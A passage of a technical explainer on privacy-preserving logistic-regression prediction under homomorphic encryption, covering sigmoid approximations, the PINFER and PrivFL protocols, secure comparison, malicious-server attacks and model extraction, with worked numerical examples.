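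| 2 | 0.881 | 0.787 | 0.862 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 1.032 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.051 | 0.985 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 1.057 | 0.818 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.885 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.408 | -1.530 |

The cubic for -8 to 8 is wrong by up to 0.11 inside its interval, and the cubic for -5 to 5 is wrong by up to about 0.05 inside its own. A wider interval makes the cubic less accurate in the middle, where many scores lie. The patient with the score -1, whose true probability is 27%, would see 35% with the first cubic and 31% with the second.

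Both cubics also produce impossible probabilities within their own intervals. The cubic for -8 to 8 exceeds 1 at scores between 4.02 and 7.05, and the one for -5 to 5 at scores between 3.21 and 4.84. The user can replace anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, but this does not stop the probability from falling as the score rises, which happens above 5.60 on the first cubic and 4.05 on the second. Beyond 9.71 and 7.02 respectively, the result drops below one half, so even the predicted class is wrong.

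In the clinic's model with the weights (-7, 1, 2), the healthiest possible patient has grades 0 and 0 and a score of -7. Her true probability is below 0.1%, but the cubic for scores from -5 to 5 gives 49%, and she cannot tell from this result that her score lay outside the interval. The server has to prevent this because it knows its weights and the permitted range of each feature, so it can work out the largest and smallest possible scores before it chooses a cubic.

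Researchers have nevertheless used such cubics widely to train models, where the errors matter less. Chen and colleagues trained a model on encrypted images to tell handwritten threes from eights, and it reached an AUC of 0.974. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 1 would be perfect. A high AUC is weak evidence that the cubic predicts probabilities accurately, because a model can rank cases well even if its probabilities are several percentage points off.

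A polynomial of higher degree follows the sigmoid more closely. *Privacy-preserving approximate GWAS computation based on homomorphic encryption* reports that the least-squares polynomial of degree 7 is off by at most about 0.032 between -8 and 8. PrivFL's method could evaluate this polynomial without another round. The user would return six ciphertexts instead of two, encrypting z², z³, ..., z⁷, and the server would combine them to remove the mask. But the results would have the scale 2^(15P), so a 256-bit message space would leave only 16 bits of precision. At that precision the highest coefficient, about -0.0000012, rounds to zero, so the parties would need a larger message space.

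More recent approximations cover much wider intervals. *LFFR* (2024) mentions a technique that works for scores from -3,000 to 3,000, and *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the use of one for scores from -64 to 64. Both papers concern fully homomorphic encryption. *Privacy-Preserving Logistic Regression Training on Large Datasets* (2024), which also concerns fully homomorphic encryption, still uses two simple cubics, one for scores from -8 to 8 and the other for scores from -16 to 16.

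### What the extra round buys

PrivFL's logistic protocol needs two round trips instead of one and d + 4 ciphertexts instead of d + 1, and its predictions are less accurate than PINFER's. A possible benefit is that the user learns σ3(t) and not t, but σ3's coefficients are public, so she can try to solve for t.

With the cubic for -8 to 8, the patient whose score is -1 decrypts 0.351473. She finds that three scores give this value: -9.17, -1 and 10.17. She knows the clinic's scores are whole numbers, so hers must be -1.

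The same reasoning works for real models, because in fixed-point encoding every score is a whole number at the scale 2^(2P). Suppose two different whole numbers T and T' gave the same value of a cubic without an x² term. Subtracting one value from the other and dividing by T - T' gives

q1 = -q3 × (T² + TT' + T'²).

The scaled coefficients q1 and q3 are whole numbers too, so this can happen only if q3 divides q1 exactly. With P = 36, the scaled q3 is around minus 100 million, and it would divide q1 only by an unlikely coincidence. Otherwise the cubic is injective on the scores that can occur. By Joye and Petitcolas's argument, the server could then have sent the encrypted score in its first reply without revealing anything extra. The user can also apply the true sigmoid to the score she recovers, which removes the error the cubic introduced.

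For a single prediction that goes straight to the user, PINFER's method is therefore better in every respect. PrivFL's method is useful when the probability must stay hidden during further calculations. Mandal and Gong first describe it for PrivFL's training phase, where the phone needs an encrypted probability to work out how the weights should change, and neither the phone nor the server should see the score. A prediction service that averaged the probabilities from several models could have a similar need. The server could add up the encrypted results and return only the total, whereas PINFER's method would show the user the score from each model.

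## Can the service return only a class label?

Yes, but the user and the server then need a private comparison, a protocol that reveals only which of two secret numbers is larger. In PINFER, Joye and Petitcolas fit this comparison into one request and one reply, though the messages are much larger than those needed to return a score.

A clinic may want to send only "high risk" or "low risk" instead of a score, to make its model harder to copy. Each score gives the patient an equation in the model's weights, which a label does not, so she needs many more labels than scores to copy the model.

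The server cannot compute a label with addition alone, just as it cannot compute the sigmoid. If it returned the encrypted score instead, as it can for a probability, the user would learn more than the label, because many scores share a label. For example, scores of -1 and -7 both mean "low risk".

The threshold can be a probability other than one half. A probability is at least 20% when the score is at least ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39. A clinic that wants this threshold can add 1.39 to θ0 and still check only the sign.

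A mask turns the question about the score's sign into a comparison of two private numbers. Suppose the user holds a random mask μ and the server holds the masked score t + μ. Neither knows t, but t is at least zero exactly when μ ≤ t + μ, provided the sum has not wrapped around. Andrew Yao posed the general problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing their wealth.

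### Comparing two numbers bit by bit

PINFER uses DGK+, a variant of the comparison protocol that Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard (2008) described in *Homomorphic encryption and secure comparison*. It compares two binary numbers in the usual way, by finding the highest position where they differ and checking which number has the 1 there.

The user holds μ and the server holds η, each ℓ bits long. At the end, each party has one bit, called a share. The shares differ if μ ≤ η and are equal otherwise, so neither share gives the answer on its own.

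1. The user encrypts each bit of μ separately under her own key and sends the ℓ ciphertexts.
2. The server picks its share δS at random. It sets s = 1 if δS = 0, and s = -1 if δS = 1.
3. For each position i, the server computes an encryption of the test value h(i) = 1 + s(μi - ηi) + (the number of higher positions where the bits differ). It also computes one extra test value, δS + (the number of all positions where the bits differ).
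4. The server multiplies each hidden test value by a new random non-zero number and returns all ℓ + 1 ciphertexts in random order.
5. The user decrypts them. Her share δU is 1 if she finds a zero, and 0 otherwise.

Addition is enough for step 3 because the server knows its own bits. The bits differ by μi where ηi is 0 and by 1 - μi where ηi is 1.

If s = 1, the test value for position i is zero only when all higher bits agree, μi is 0 and ηi is 1, which means μ < η. The extra value is zero only when μ = η. If s = -1, a zero test value means μ > η, and the extra value is never zero.

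Take μ = 5, which is 101 in binary, and η = 6, which is 110.

| Position | Bit of μ | Bit of η | Higher positions that differ | Test value if δS = 0 | Test value if δS = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (highest) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Extra value | | | 2 in total | 2 | 3 |

If the server picked δS = 0, the user finds a zero and her share is 1. If it picked δS = 1, she finds no zero and her share is 0. The shares differ in both cases, which shows that 5 ≤ 6.

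The random multipliers hide the nonzero test values. With δS = 0, a modulus of 35 and the multipliers 12, 9, 19 and 4, the test values 1, 0, 3 and 2 become 12, 0, 22 and 8. Without the multipliers, the user could see how many bits differ. The shuffling hides the position of the zero. If the user knew that the zero came from position 1, she could conclude that η starts with 11 and must be 6 or 7.

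As in the linear protocol, the server must put fresh randomness into every ciphertext it returns. Joye and Petitcolas's formula does this by adding the constants in encrypted form. With Paillier encryption, adding them unencrypted would create a serious leak, because the user could guess a small test value, divide the decrypted number by it to get the multiplier, and check her guess against the random number inside the ciphertext.

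Experts have made mistakes with these protocols too. Damgård, Geisler and Krøigaard (2008) reported in *A correction to "Efficient and Secure Comparison for On-Line Auctions"* that the encryption scheme they had designed for their protocol was insecure without a small change. PINFER's estimates assume Paillier's scheme, so this flaw does not affect them. Veugen's *Correction to "Improving the DGK comparison protocol"* (2018) fixed his 2012 version for encrypted inputs, which sometimes gave the wrong answer. TNO PET Lab's open-source implementation, *Secure Comparison*, includes his fix.

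### One request and one reply

Combining the two tools directly would need an extra round trip, because the server would have to send the user a masked score before the two could compare it with the mask. Joye and Petitcolas avoid this by starting from the dual version, where the server has already published its encrypted weights and the user computes the masked score herself.

Let ℓ be large enough that the score always lies strictly between -2^ℓ and 2^ℓ.

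1. The user picks a random mask μ between 2^ℓ - 1 and 2^(ℓ+κ) - 1, where κ is a security parameter. She computes an encryption of t* = t + μ under the server's key. She also encrypts the last ℓ bits of μ one by one under her own key, and sends everything to the server.
2. The server decrypts t* and takes its last ℓ bits as η. It uses the next higher bit of t* as its share δS, instead of a random bit. It then computes the test values and returns them.
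3. The user looks for a zero, which gives her share δU. She compares this share with the next higher bit of her own mask, the one just above the last ℓ. If the two bits differ, the score is at least zero.

In the clinic's first model, with weights (-7, 1, 2) and grades from 0 to 4, scores run from -7 to 5, so ℓ = 3 is enough. Suppose κ is also 3, so masks run from 7 to 63, and two patients both happen to pick 45, which is 101101 in binary.

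| | Patient with grades 2 and 3 | Patient with grades 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Score t | 1 | -7 |
| Masked score t* | 46 (101110) | 38 (100110) |
| Last three bits of the mask | 5 (101) | 5 (101) |
| Last three bits of t*, η | 6 (110) | 6 (110) |
| Server's share δS | 1 | 0 |
| Zero among the test values? | no | yes |
| User's share δU | 0 | 1 |
| Next bit of the mask | 1 | 1 |
| Result | bits differ: high risk | bits equal: low risk |

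The comparison is the same as in the previous example, 5 against 6, but the patients get different labels because the server's share is different.

Dividing t* and μ by 2^ℓ and dropping the remainders gives two quotients. The first minus the second, plus 1 if the last ℓ bits of μ are at most η, equals 1 when the score is at least zero and 0 when it is negative. For the two patients this gives 5 - 5 + 1 = 1 and 4 - 5 + 1 = 0. Since the result can only be 0 or 1, the user only needs to know whether it is odd or even, which depends on the last bit of each quotient and the result of the comparison. The server's quotient ends in δS, and the comparison result also contains δS, so the two cancel. This leaves the user's share and one bit of her own mask, so the server never has to send her its share.

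The user learns only the label. Her share can be computed from the label and her own mask, and the other numbers she decrypts are random, so a simulator that knows the label can produce a convincing reply.

The guarantee on the server's side is slightly weaker than in the dual protocol for scores, where the mask came from the whole message space and hid the score perfectly. Here the sum of the score and the mask must not wrap around, so the mask has to come from a smaller range, and a masked score at the very edge of that range reveals information about the score. In the example, a clinic that decrypts 0 knows that the mask was 7 and the score -7. The probability of such a leak is at most about 1 in 2^κ, which is negligible for the value κ = 95 that Joye and Petitcolas use in their estimates.

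### Message sizes

The estimates use the earlier example of 30 features, 53-bit precision and a 2,048-bit Paillier modulus, so ℓ = 2 × 53 + 5 = 111 and each ciphertext takes 512 bytes.

| | Ciphertexts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Server publishes its weights and public key once | 31 | about 16 kB |
| User sends the masked score and the bits of the mask | 112 | about 56 kB |
| Server returns the test values | 112 | about 56 kB |

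The server also needs the user's public key, another quarter of a kilobyte.

Nearly all of this data comes from encrypting single bits, so the size depends on the precision and hardly on the number of features. A precision of 53 bits is more than a label usually needs. With 16 bits, ℓ falls to 37 and each message shrinks to 19 kB. The rounding errors in the score then add up to less than 0.0005, so only patients whose scores are that close to the threshold could get the wrong label.

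Encrypting the bits with a different scheme would shrink the messages further. Joye and Petitcolas allow the two parties to use different schemes, and the user only has to recognise a zero, which is easy with elliptic-curve ElGamal. A ciphertext in that scheme is two curve points, about 66 bytes on a common 256-bit curve. Even with 111-bit scores, each message would then be under 8 kB.

Joye and Petitcolas seem to have used a less efficient version of the comparison in their own timing tests. They report comparing numbers of 193 to 221 bits, which fits the length of the whole mask, ℓ + κ, rather than just its last ℓ bits.

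### The classifier by Bost and colleagues

PINFER improves on the linear classifier of Bost and colleagues, which they also call a hyperplane classifier because the points with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the two classes. In Bost and colleagues' design, the server encrypts its weights, the user computes the encrypted score, and the two run a comparison protocol from which the user learns the sign of the score. They built the comparison as a separate module so that other classifiers could use it.

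| | Model with 30 features | Model with 47 features |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute the score | under 10 ms | 24 ms |
| Time to compare | 194 ms | 194 ms |
| Total time | 204 ms | 217 ms |
| Data sent | 35.84 kB | 40.19 kB |
| Interactions | 7 | 7 |

These figures were measured on a 2.66 GHz processor with a network latency of 40 milliseconds. The comparison takes up about 90% or more of the time, and its running time does not depend on the number of features.

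PINFER cuts the seven interactions to one request and one reply, but sends about three times as much data, partly because its keys are longer. In the tests by Bost and colleagues, 17 more features added 4.35 kB, or 256 bytes per feature, the size of a Paillier ciphertext with a 1,024-bit modulus. With keys of that length, PINFER's messages would shrink to 28 kB each way, but 1,024 bits is too short for data that must stay secret for long.

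To return only the most probable class, a logistic model with more than two classes needs a private search for the largest of several scores, which takes many comparisons. Bost and colleagues built such a search for naive Bayes classifiers, which also choose the class with the largest sum. With 5 classes and 9 features, a prediction took 1.42 seconds and 42 interactions. With 24 classes and 70 features, it took 3.81 seconds, 166 interactions and 1.9 MB of data.

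### Faster comparisons

Comparison protocols have become faster since then. In *A Method for Securely Comparing Integers using Binary Trees*, Tueno, Janneck and Boehm (2023) timed several of them on a laptop with elliptic-curve ElGamal encryption. For 128-bit numbers, the original DGK protocol took 354 milliseconds, Veugen's improved version took 222, and a version by Marc Joye and Fariborz Salehi took 249. Their method, which arranges the server's number as a binary tree, took 203 milliseconds. It can also split the answer into shares and let the server choose its share, so it could probably replace DGK+ in PINFER.

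The version by Joye and Salehi halves the number of ciphertexts in the reply, but PINFER cannot use it unchanged. The server's share in that version depends on how many 1 bits its number contains, whereas PINFER requires the share to be a particular bit of the masked score.

*Lightweight secure integer comparison* (Veugen, 2022) reduced the work further, to fewer modular multiplications than a single Paillier encryption takes. Other systems don't encrypt any bits. *Secure and Efficient L^p-Norm Computation for Two-Party Learning Applications* (2025), for example, splits both numbers into short chunks and compares the chunks by oblivious transfer, in which one party picks an item from the other's list without revealing which. Combining the results for all the chunks takes further exchanges between the parties. DGK-style comparison is also still used, for instance for private decision trees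 in *Enhanced Outsourced and Secure Inference for Tall Sparse Decision Trees* (2025).

### A cheaper protocol that leaks

Joye and Petitcolas also propose a heuristic protocol without DGK+, in which the server returns a single ciphertext. The user sends her encrypted features, as for a linear prediction. The server picks a random positive multiplier λ and a random shift ν between 0 and λ - 1, and returns an encryption of

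v = λt + ν.

The user decrypts v and looks at its sign. Multiplying by λ does not change the sign of the score, and the shift is too small to change it. Even for t = -1, v is at most -λ + (λ - 1) = -1. In the original description, λ and ν may also both be negative, in which case the server reverses the sign of the result. The request takes about 15 kB and the reply half a kilobyte, compared with 112 kB for both messages of the provably secure protocol.

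The weakness is that v tends to be large when the score is large. Joye and Petitcolas concede this and offer no formal proof of security. They note that if scores are either very large or very small, the size of v alone can reveal which kind of score the user has.

For example, suppose the clinic picks λ uniformly from 1 to 1,000. A score of -1 never puts v below -1,000, but a score of -7 does about 85% of the time. A patient who decrypts -5,000 therefore knows that her score is at most -5. Since she also knows her own grades, she learns more about the clinic's weights than she would from the label alone. Real multipliers can have over 1,900 bits, but their size does not prevent this leak, because v still grows in proportion to the score.

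The patient can learn even more by submitting the same grades repeatedly. The clinic picks a new λ and ν each time, so the replies vary, but they average about -250 for a score of -1, about -2,750 for -6 and about -3,250 for -7. A few hundred replies are usually enough to tell -6 from -7. The clinic cannot detect the repetition from the ciphertexts, because new encryptions of the same grades look unrelated. With the DGK+ version, she would get the same label every time and learn nothing new.

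## What does the server learn about the user?

In a linear prediction where the user encrypts her features under her own key, the server learns nothing about them, even if it deviates from the protocol. It still sees when and how often she requests predictions, and it can send her a false result. Her protection is weaker in protocols where the server holds the secret key. In PrivFL's logistic protocol, where she decrypts and re-encrypts intermediate values, the security proof covers only a semi-honest server.

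### Why the ciphertexts reveal nothing

The proof shows that any method of learning the input would also break the encryption. Suppose the clinic had a way to tell a request with grades 2 and 3 from a request with grades 0 and 0, noticeably better than by guessing. One can turn the first request into the second by changing one ciphertext at a time:

E(2), E(3) → E(0), E(3) → E(0), E(0).

If the clinic's method can distinguish the two ends, it must give different results before and after at least one of the two steps. If that is the first step, an opponent in the test for semantic security could submit the messages 2 and 0, receive an encryption of one of them, pair it with their own encryption of 3, and run the clinic's method on the pair. The result would show which message was encrypted, which semantic security rules out.

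With d features there are d steps, so the clinic's advantage over guessing is at most d times the best possible advantage against a single ciphertext. For 30 features, the extra factor of 30 makes no practical difference. Mandal and Gong give this argument in one sentence.

The argument holds whatever the clinic does with the ciphertexts. The patient sends her only message before the clinic replies, so even a malicious clinic cannot influence what she sends. Nuida (2022), in *How to Handle Invalid Queries for Malicious-Private Protocols Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, calls this reasoning basically correct when the server does not interact with the user midway. The argument does assume that the patient's software follows the protocol, since a malicious clinic that also writes her app could make it send her grades.

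### When the server holds the key

In PINFER's protocol for class labels, the user sends a masked score that the server can decrypt, so only the mask protects her features. The mask is just large enough to hide a score of the expected size. A malicious server can publish weights so large that the score exceeds this size and the mask no longer fully hides it. The user cannot check for this because she receives the weights encrypted.

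In the clinic's label example, the masks ran up to 63. Suppose the clinic publishes encryptions of the weights (0, 64, 320) instead of (-7, 1, 2). A patient with grades 2 and 3 and the mask 45 then sends an encryption of

64 × 2 + 320 × 3 + 45 = 1133.

The clinic divides by 64 and gets 17 with a remainder of 45. Since 17 = 2 + 5 × 3 and no grade exceeds 4, her grades must be 2 and 3. The remainder is her mask, so the clinic can also compute 46, the masked score she should have sent, and continue the protocol with it. She receives the correct label and doesn't notice that the clinic has learned her grades.

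A 2,048-bit key is large enough for a server to extract all 30 features of the PINFER example from one request. Joye and Petitcolas assume that both sides follow the protocol, so this does not contradict their security claim. But a user who doesn't trust the server should use the label protocol only if the server proves that its encrypted weights lie within the agreed range.

The dual version for scores withstands this attack, because its mask comes from the whole message space. There the server can cheat with the key itself. Paillier's scheme needs a modulus N = pq that shares no factor with (p - 1)(q - 1), and a server that picks 5 and 11 violates this condition. The random factor r^55 in every encryption then leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 modulo 11, whatever r is. Suppose the model has one feature, and the clinic publishes the number 2 as its encrypted weight and a ciphertext with remainder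 1 as its constant. The remainder of the patient's message modulo 11 then gives away her grade:

| Grade | Remainder modulo 11 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or 10 |
| 1 | 2 or 9 |
| 2 | 4 or 7 |
| 3 | 3 or 8 |
| 4 | 5 or 6 |

The same trick works with realistically sized primes if a feature has few possible values. In the dual version, the user therefore needs a proof that the server's key is well formed. In the original version, she makes the key herself, so neither attack is possible.

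### What the server sees without decrypting

The proofs concern only the contents of the messages. The server also sees that a message arrived, and this can be informative.

| Visible to the server | What it may suggest |
|---|---|
| Number of ciphertexts | how many features the user supplied, usually the same for everyone |
| Time and number of requests | a patient who asks every week is probably monitoring an illness |
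| Network address | her location, employer or identity |
| Public key | which requests came from the same person |

The server can also infer something from the user's choice of service, since someone who contacts a heart-disease model is presumably worried about her heart. Message sizes do not depend on the grades, because every ciphertext is a number below N² and the user's software can send them all at the same length.

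A reused public key works like a pseudonym. In PrivFL the server already has each user's key, so it can recognise a user whenever she returns. In PINFER a user could create a new key for each request, but she would have to find two new primes each time. A new key helps only if she also hides her network address, for instance with an anonymity network.

### False answers and how to check them

A malicious server can return a made-up score or compute one with different weights, and the user will still decrypt a plausible number. For example, it could tell users apart by their keys and use a worse model for some than for others.

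The user could try to check whether the server is using false weights by submitting test cases whose correct scores she knows. This works badly for linear models. Suppose the clinic's weights are (-7, 1, 2), and it has published that a patient with grades 2 and 2 scores -1. The weights (-7, 2, 1) give that patient the same score, but they give a patient with grades 0 and 4 a score of -3 instead of 1, and so the wrong label. A server that knows the test cases can find false weights that pass them all if fewer than d + 1 are independent. With d + 1 independent test cases, the user could solve for the weights herself.

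For proper verification, the server must commit to one set of weights and prove that it computed each reply from those weights and the user's ciphertexts. The zero-knowledge proofs that Goethals and colleagues considered too slow for data mining would do this.

The dual version allows a check that needs less computation. The published ciphertexts already commit the server to its weights, and decrypting a Paillier ciphertext also yields the random number used to encrypt it. If the server returns this number with the masked score, the user can encrypt the score again with the same number and compare the result with the ciphertext she sent. In the earlier example with N = 35, the ciphertext 979 contained the message 7 and the random number 34, and (1 + 7 × 35) × 34^35 mod 1225 = 979. If the key is well formed, no other pair gives 979, so the server cannot misreport the result. Users would still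 have to compare the encrypted weights they received to be sure that everyone got the same ones.

### Attacks on verifiable homomorphic encryption

Researchers have tried to build a check of the result into fully homomorphic encryption. A verifiable scheme must accept every correct result and reject a wrong one with overwhelming probability. General-purpose proofs achieve this, but they are very slow here because some operations, such as refreshing a ciphertext, are hard to express in them. In *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption*, Cheon and Jang (2025) broke three faster designs from 2024.

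Replication encoding, a design by Chatel and colleagues, packs several numbers into one ciphertext. Half the positions hold copies of the user's message, and the other half hold test values with known results. The server does not know which are which, but it can compare the encrypted numbers with one another. For the contents (v1, m, m, v2), this gives an encryption of (0, 1, 1, 0), which marks the copies. The server uses these marks to insert a false result only where the copies are. This attack always succeeds, although the server never learns the positions.

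Chatel and colleagues' other design, polynomial encoding, hides the message m and a test value v in a polynomial in Y, with m at Y = 0 and v at a secret point Y = α. The server computes both the honest result F(Y) and a false one G(Y), and returns

H(Y) = G(Y) + (F(Y) - G(Y)) × Y^φ(t).

The size of the message space is t, and φ(t) is an exponent for which α^φ(t) = 1 modulo t. The formula gives F(α) at Y = α, so the test succeeds, and it gives G(0), the false result, at Y = 0. This attack also always succeeds, provided the user helps the server simplify its polynomials, which the design allows.

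In the last scheme, by Albrecht and colleagues, the user mixes 11 copies of each of 105 inputs with 10 test values. The attacker falsifies the result for every input in which five chosen bits are all 1, about one in 32. The attack succeeds if this affects at least one real input and none of the test values, which has a probability of

(1 - (31/32)^105) × (31/32)^10 ≈ 70.2%.

The recommended settings use 10 test values, which were supposed to reduce an attacker's chance of success to about 1 in 2^80. Cheon and Jang estimate that achieving this would take about 14,000 test values.

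All three attacks compute functions that require more than addition, so they do not apply directly to PINFER's linear protocol. They do show that hiding a test inside the same encryption the server computes with is risky.

### Reactions that leak

A malicious server can also learn from what the user does after decrypting a false answer. Suppose the clinic adds 1000 × (x1 - 2) to the encrypted score, which takes only additions and multiplications by known constants. Patients whose first grade is 2 receive their correct score. Any other patient gets a score that is off by at least 1,000, and her app may report an error or resend the request. The clinic then knows whether the grade was 2. If the same patient returns with the same grades, four such replies are enough to find her first grade.

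The false answer can also be plausible. With the weights (-5, 2, 0), the score is positive only if the first grade is 3 or 4. If the patient books an appointment after seeing "high risk", she reveals something about that grade to the clinic.

Semantic security cannot prevent this, because it protects only the ciphertexts and the information comes from her behaviour. Her software can at least avoid automatic retries and error reports. Verifying the server's answers would rule out both tricks. Cheon and Jang argue more generally that without integrity checks, an attacker can undermine the secrecy of ciphertexts by manipulating them.

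### When the user decrypts midway

In PrivFL's logistic protocol, the server sends an encryption of a masked score z, and the user returns encryptions of z² and of the cubic's value at z. Mandal and Gong's proof of input privacy covers only the d encrypted features. For a semi-honest server, its step-by-step argument also works with the two extra ciphertexts, because anyone who knows the features, the weights and the server's mask can compute z.

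A malicious server can replace E(z) with any ciphertext, including one built from the user's own request. The user then decrypts it, computes with the number and encrypts the result. The server sees only ciphertexts, but semantic security alone does not show that this is safe, because its definition gives the adversary no user who will decrypt and compute with ciphertexts the adversary chooses.

Akavia, Gentry and colleagues (2022), in *Achievable CCA2 Relaxation for Homomorphic Encryption*, proved that the difference matters. They constructed an encryption scheme that is semantically secure but gives no protection in a protocol of this kind. They start from any semantically secure scheme E with a very large message space and a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Then they add a trapdoor:

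- The user's software picks a random secret message m* and includes E(m*) and f(m*) in the public key.
- Messages are pairs (m1, m2), which normally encrypt to (E(m1), E(m2)). But if f(m2) = f(m*), the encryption step outputs the pair unencrypted.

Nobody can find a message that triggers the trapdoor, because that would mean reversing f or decrypting E(m*). The new scheme is therefore still semantically secure. In the simplest case, where the user merely decrypts and re-encrypts, the attack takes three steps:

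1. The user encrypts her input x as (E(x), E(x)) and sends it.
2. The server replaces the second half with E(m*), which it copies from her public key, and returns (E(x), E(m*)).
3. The user decrypts this to (x, m*) and encrypts the pair again. The second half triggers the trapdoor, so she sends x in the clear.

The server never needs to know m*. With a small change, the construction also works when the user applies some other function before encrypting.

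Akavia and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, funcCPA. The opponent takes the same test as for semantic security but may also submit ciphertexts, each with a function from an agreed list, and receive a fresh encryption of the function's result. A scheme is funcCPA-secure if the opponent still cannot do noticeably better than guessing. Akavia and colleagues prove that such a scheme protects the user's input from malicious servers in every protocol where the user helps only by returning fresh encryptions of this kind. An even stronger standard notion lets the opponent request decryptions, but no homomorphic scheme can meet it, because the opponent could add 1 to the test ciphertext, ask for the decryption and subtract 1.

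Several lattice-based schemes meet a version of funcCPA in which the user encrypts each reply under the next key in a series. Akavia and colleagues also prove that a semantically secure scheme is funcCPA-secure for every function the server could compute itself, provided the result looks like a fresh encryption. Paillier's scheme satisfies this condition for sums and multiples, because multiplying any ciphertext by a new encryption of zero makes it look fresh. But PrivFL's user returns a square and a cubic, which the server cannot compute without her, so this theorem does not apply.

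Neither Akavia and colleagues nor Nuida describes an attack on Paillier's scheme or on the Joye-Libert scheme that PrivFL uses, so their results do not show that PrivFL's logistic protocol is broken. The protocol still lacks a proof of security against malicious servers.

### Rejecting invalid ciphertexts

Nuida examined what happens when the server sends something that is not a valid ciphertext. The user's natural response, rejecting it and stopping, can reveal part of the user's input to the server.

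Nuida's example uses FHEW, a fully homomorphic scheme for single bits. Roughly, the scheme places the bit on a circle of q positions, with 0 near position 0 and 1 near position q/4, and hides the position with the secret key. The server adds q/4 to the encryption of one of the user's bits and sends it back. If the bit was 0, the result is a valid encryption of 1 and the user continues. If it was 1, the result lies near q/2, which encodes neither 0 nor 1, so she aborts. The server learns the bit by seeing whether she aborts.

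As a remedy, Nuida proposes a "silent abort", in which the user answers an invalid ciphertext with a fresh encryption of zero and carries on. The proof covers certain fully homomorphic schemes and assumes that publishing an encryption of the secret key is safe. Nuida left the question open for additively homomorphic schemes.

The example was a response to an earlier version of the work on funcCPA that did not specify how to treat invalid ciphertexts. Akavia and colleagues reply that Nuida used a different definition under the same name, and that their theorem holds if the test treats invalid ciphertexts exactly as the user does. The two positions are compatible, because under both, the security proof has to include the user's error handling.

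This particular leak does not affect Paillier's scheme. With a proper key, every number below N² that shares no factor with N is a valid ciphertext, so anyone can check whether a ciphertext is valid. Nuida proves that rejection does no additional harm when such a public check is possible.

### How long the secrecy lasts

Paillier's scheme and the Joye-Libert scheme protect the features only while nobody can factor the user's modulus, so a stored request may become readable decades later. Genetic data would still matter by then, though blood test results may not.

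*Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer used the AI model Claude in September 2026 to help factor a 270-digit number, by coordinating computing capacity rather than through a new algorithm. The number has about 900 bits, close to the 1,024-bit keys in the tests by Bost and colleagues. Shor's algorithm could factor even 2,048-bit numbers efficiently, but it needs a quantum computer that nobody has built yet.

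On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a deadline of 1 January for these systems under CNSA 2.0, the agency's set of approved algorithms. The deadline does not apply to ordinary prediction services.

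Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times had already reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the research did not break RSA-2048. RSA-2048 and Paillier's scheme with a 2,048-bit key both rely on a 2,048-bit product of two primes. It is not publicly known whether the findings affect Paillier's scheme in some other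 way.

Using post-quantum cryptography for the internet connection would stop outsiders from recording requests and reading them later, but it would not protect the user from the server, which receives the Paillier ciphertexts. For that, she needs either PINFER's dual version for scores, where the mask protects her permanently, or a homomorphic scheme that does not depend on factoring, such as one based on lattices, which has different trade-offs.

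## What does an honest answer reveal about the model?

Each exact score gives the user one linear equation in the model's d + 1 weights, so she can recover the whole model with d + 1 suitable queries while following the protocol. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the information is in the scores she is entitled to decrypt.

The score gives the user some information about the model. In their proof for linear predictions, Mandal and Gong write that the user "learns no information about the model after one query", but this is true only of the ciphertext, which reveals nothing beyond the score. Suppose a user knows that the clinic's three weights are whole numbers from -10 to 10, which allows 9,261 models. If grades 2 and 2 give a score of -1, only 185 of these models remain. With grades 0 and 0, she would learn one weight exactly, because the score is then θ0.

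### Solving for the weights

Take the clinic's first model, with the weights (-7, 1, 2). A user who does not know them submits three sets of grades:

| Grades | Equation for the score | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | θ0 + 2θ1 + 2θ2 | -1 | 0.268941 |
| 3 and 2 | θ0 + 3θ1 + 2θ2 | 0 | 0.500000 |
| 2 and 4 | θ0 + 2θ1 + 4θ2 | 3 | 0.952574 |

If the service returns scores, she needs only a few subtractions:

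1. The second score minus the first gives θ1 = 1.
2. The third score minus the first gives 2θ2 = 4, so θ2 = 2.
3. The first equation then gives θ0 = -1 - 2 - 4 = -7.

She can now work out the predictions for the other 22 possible pairs of grades herself.

The equations must be independent, which for two features means that the three pairs of grades do not lie on a straight line. The pairs (2, 2), (3, 1) and (0, 4) would not work, because the grades in each pair add up to 4 and the third equation therefore follows from the other two.

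If the service returns probabilities, the user first inverts the sigmoid with t = ln(ŷ/(1 - ŷ)), which turns the three probabilities in the table back into the scores -1, 0 and 3. A logistic model is therefore as easy to copy as a linear one. PrivFL's cubic does not prevent this, since she can normally solve it for the score.

### The attack on commercial services

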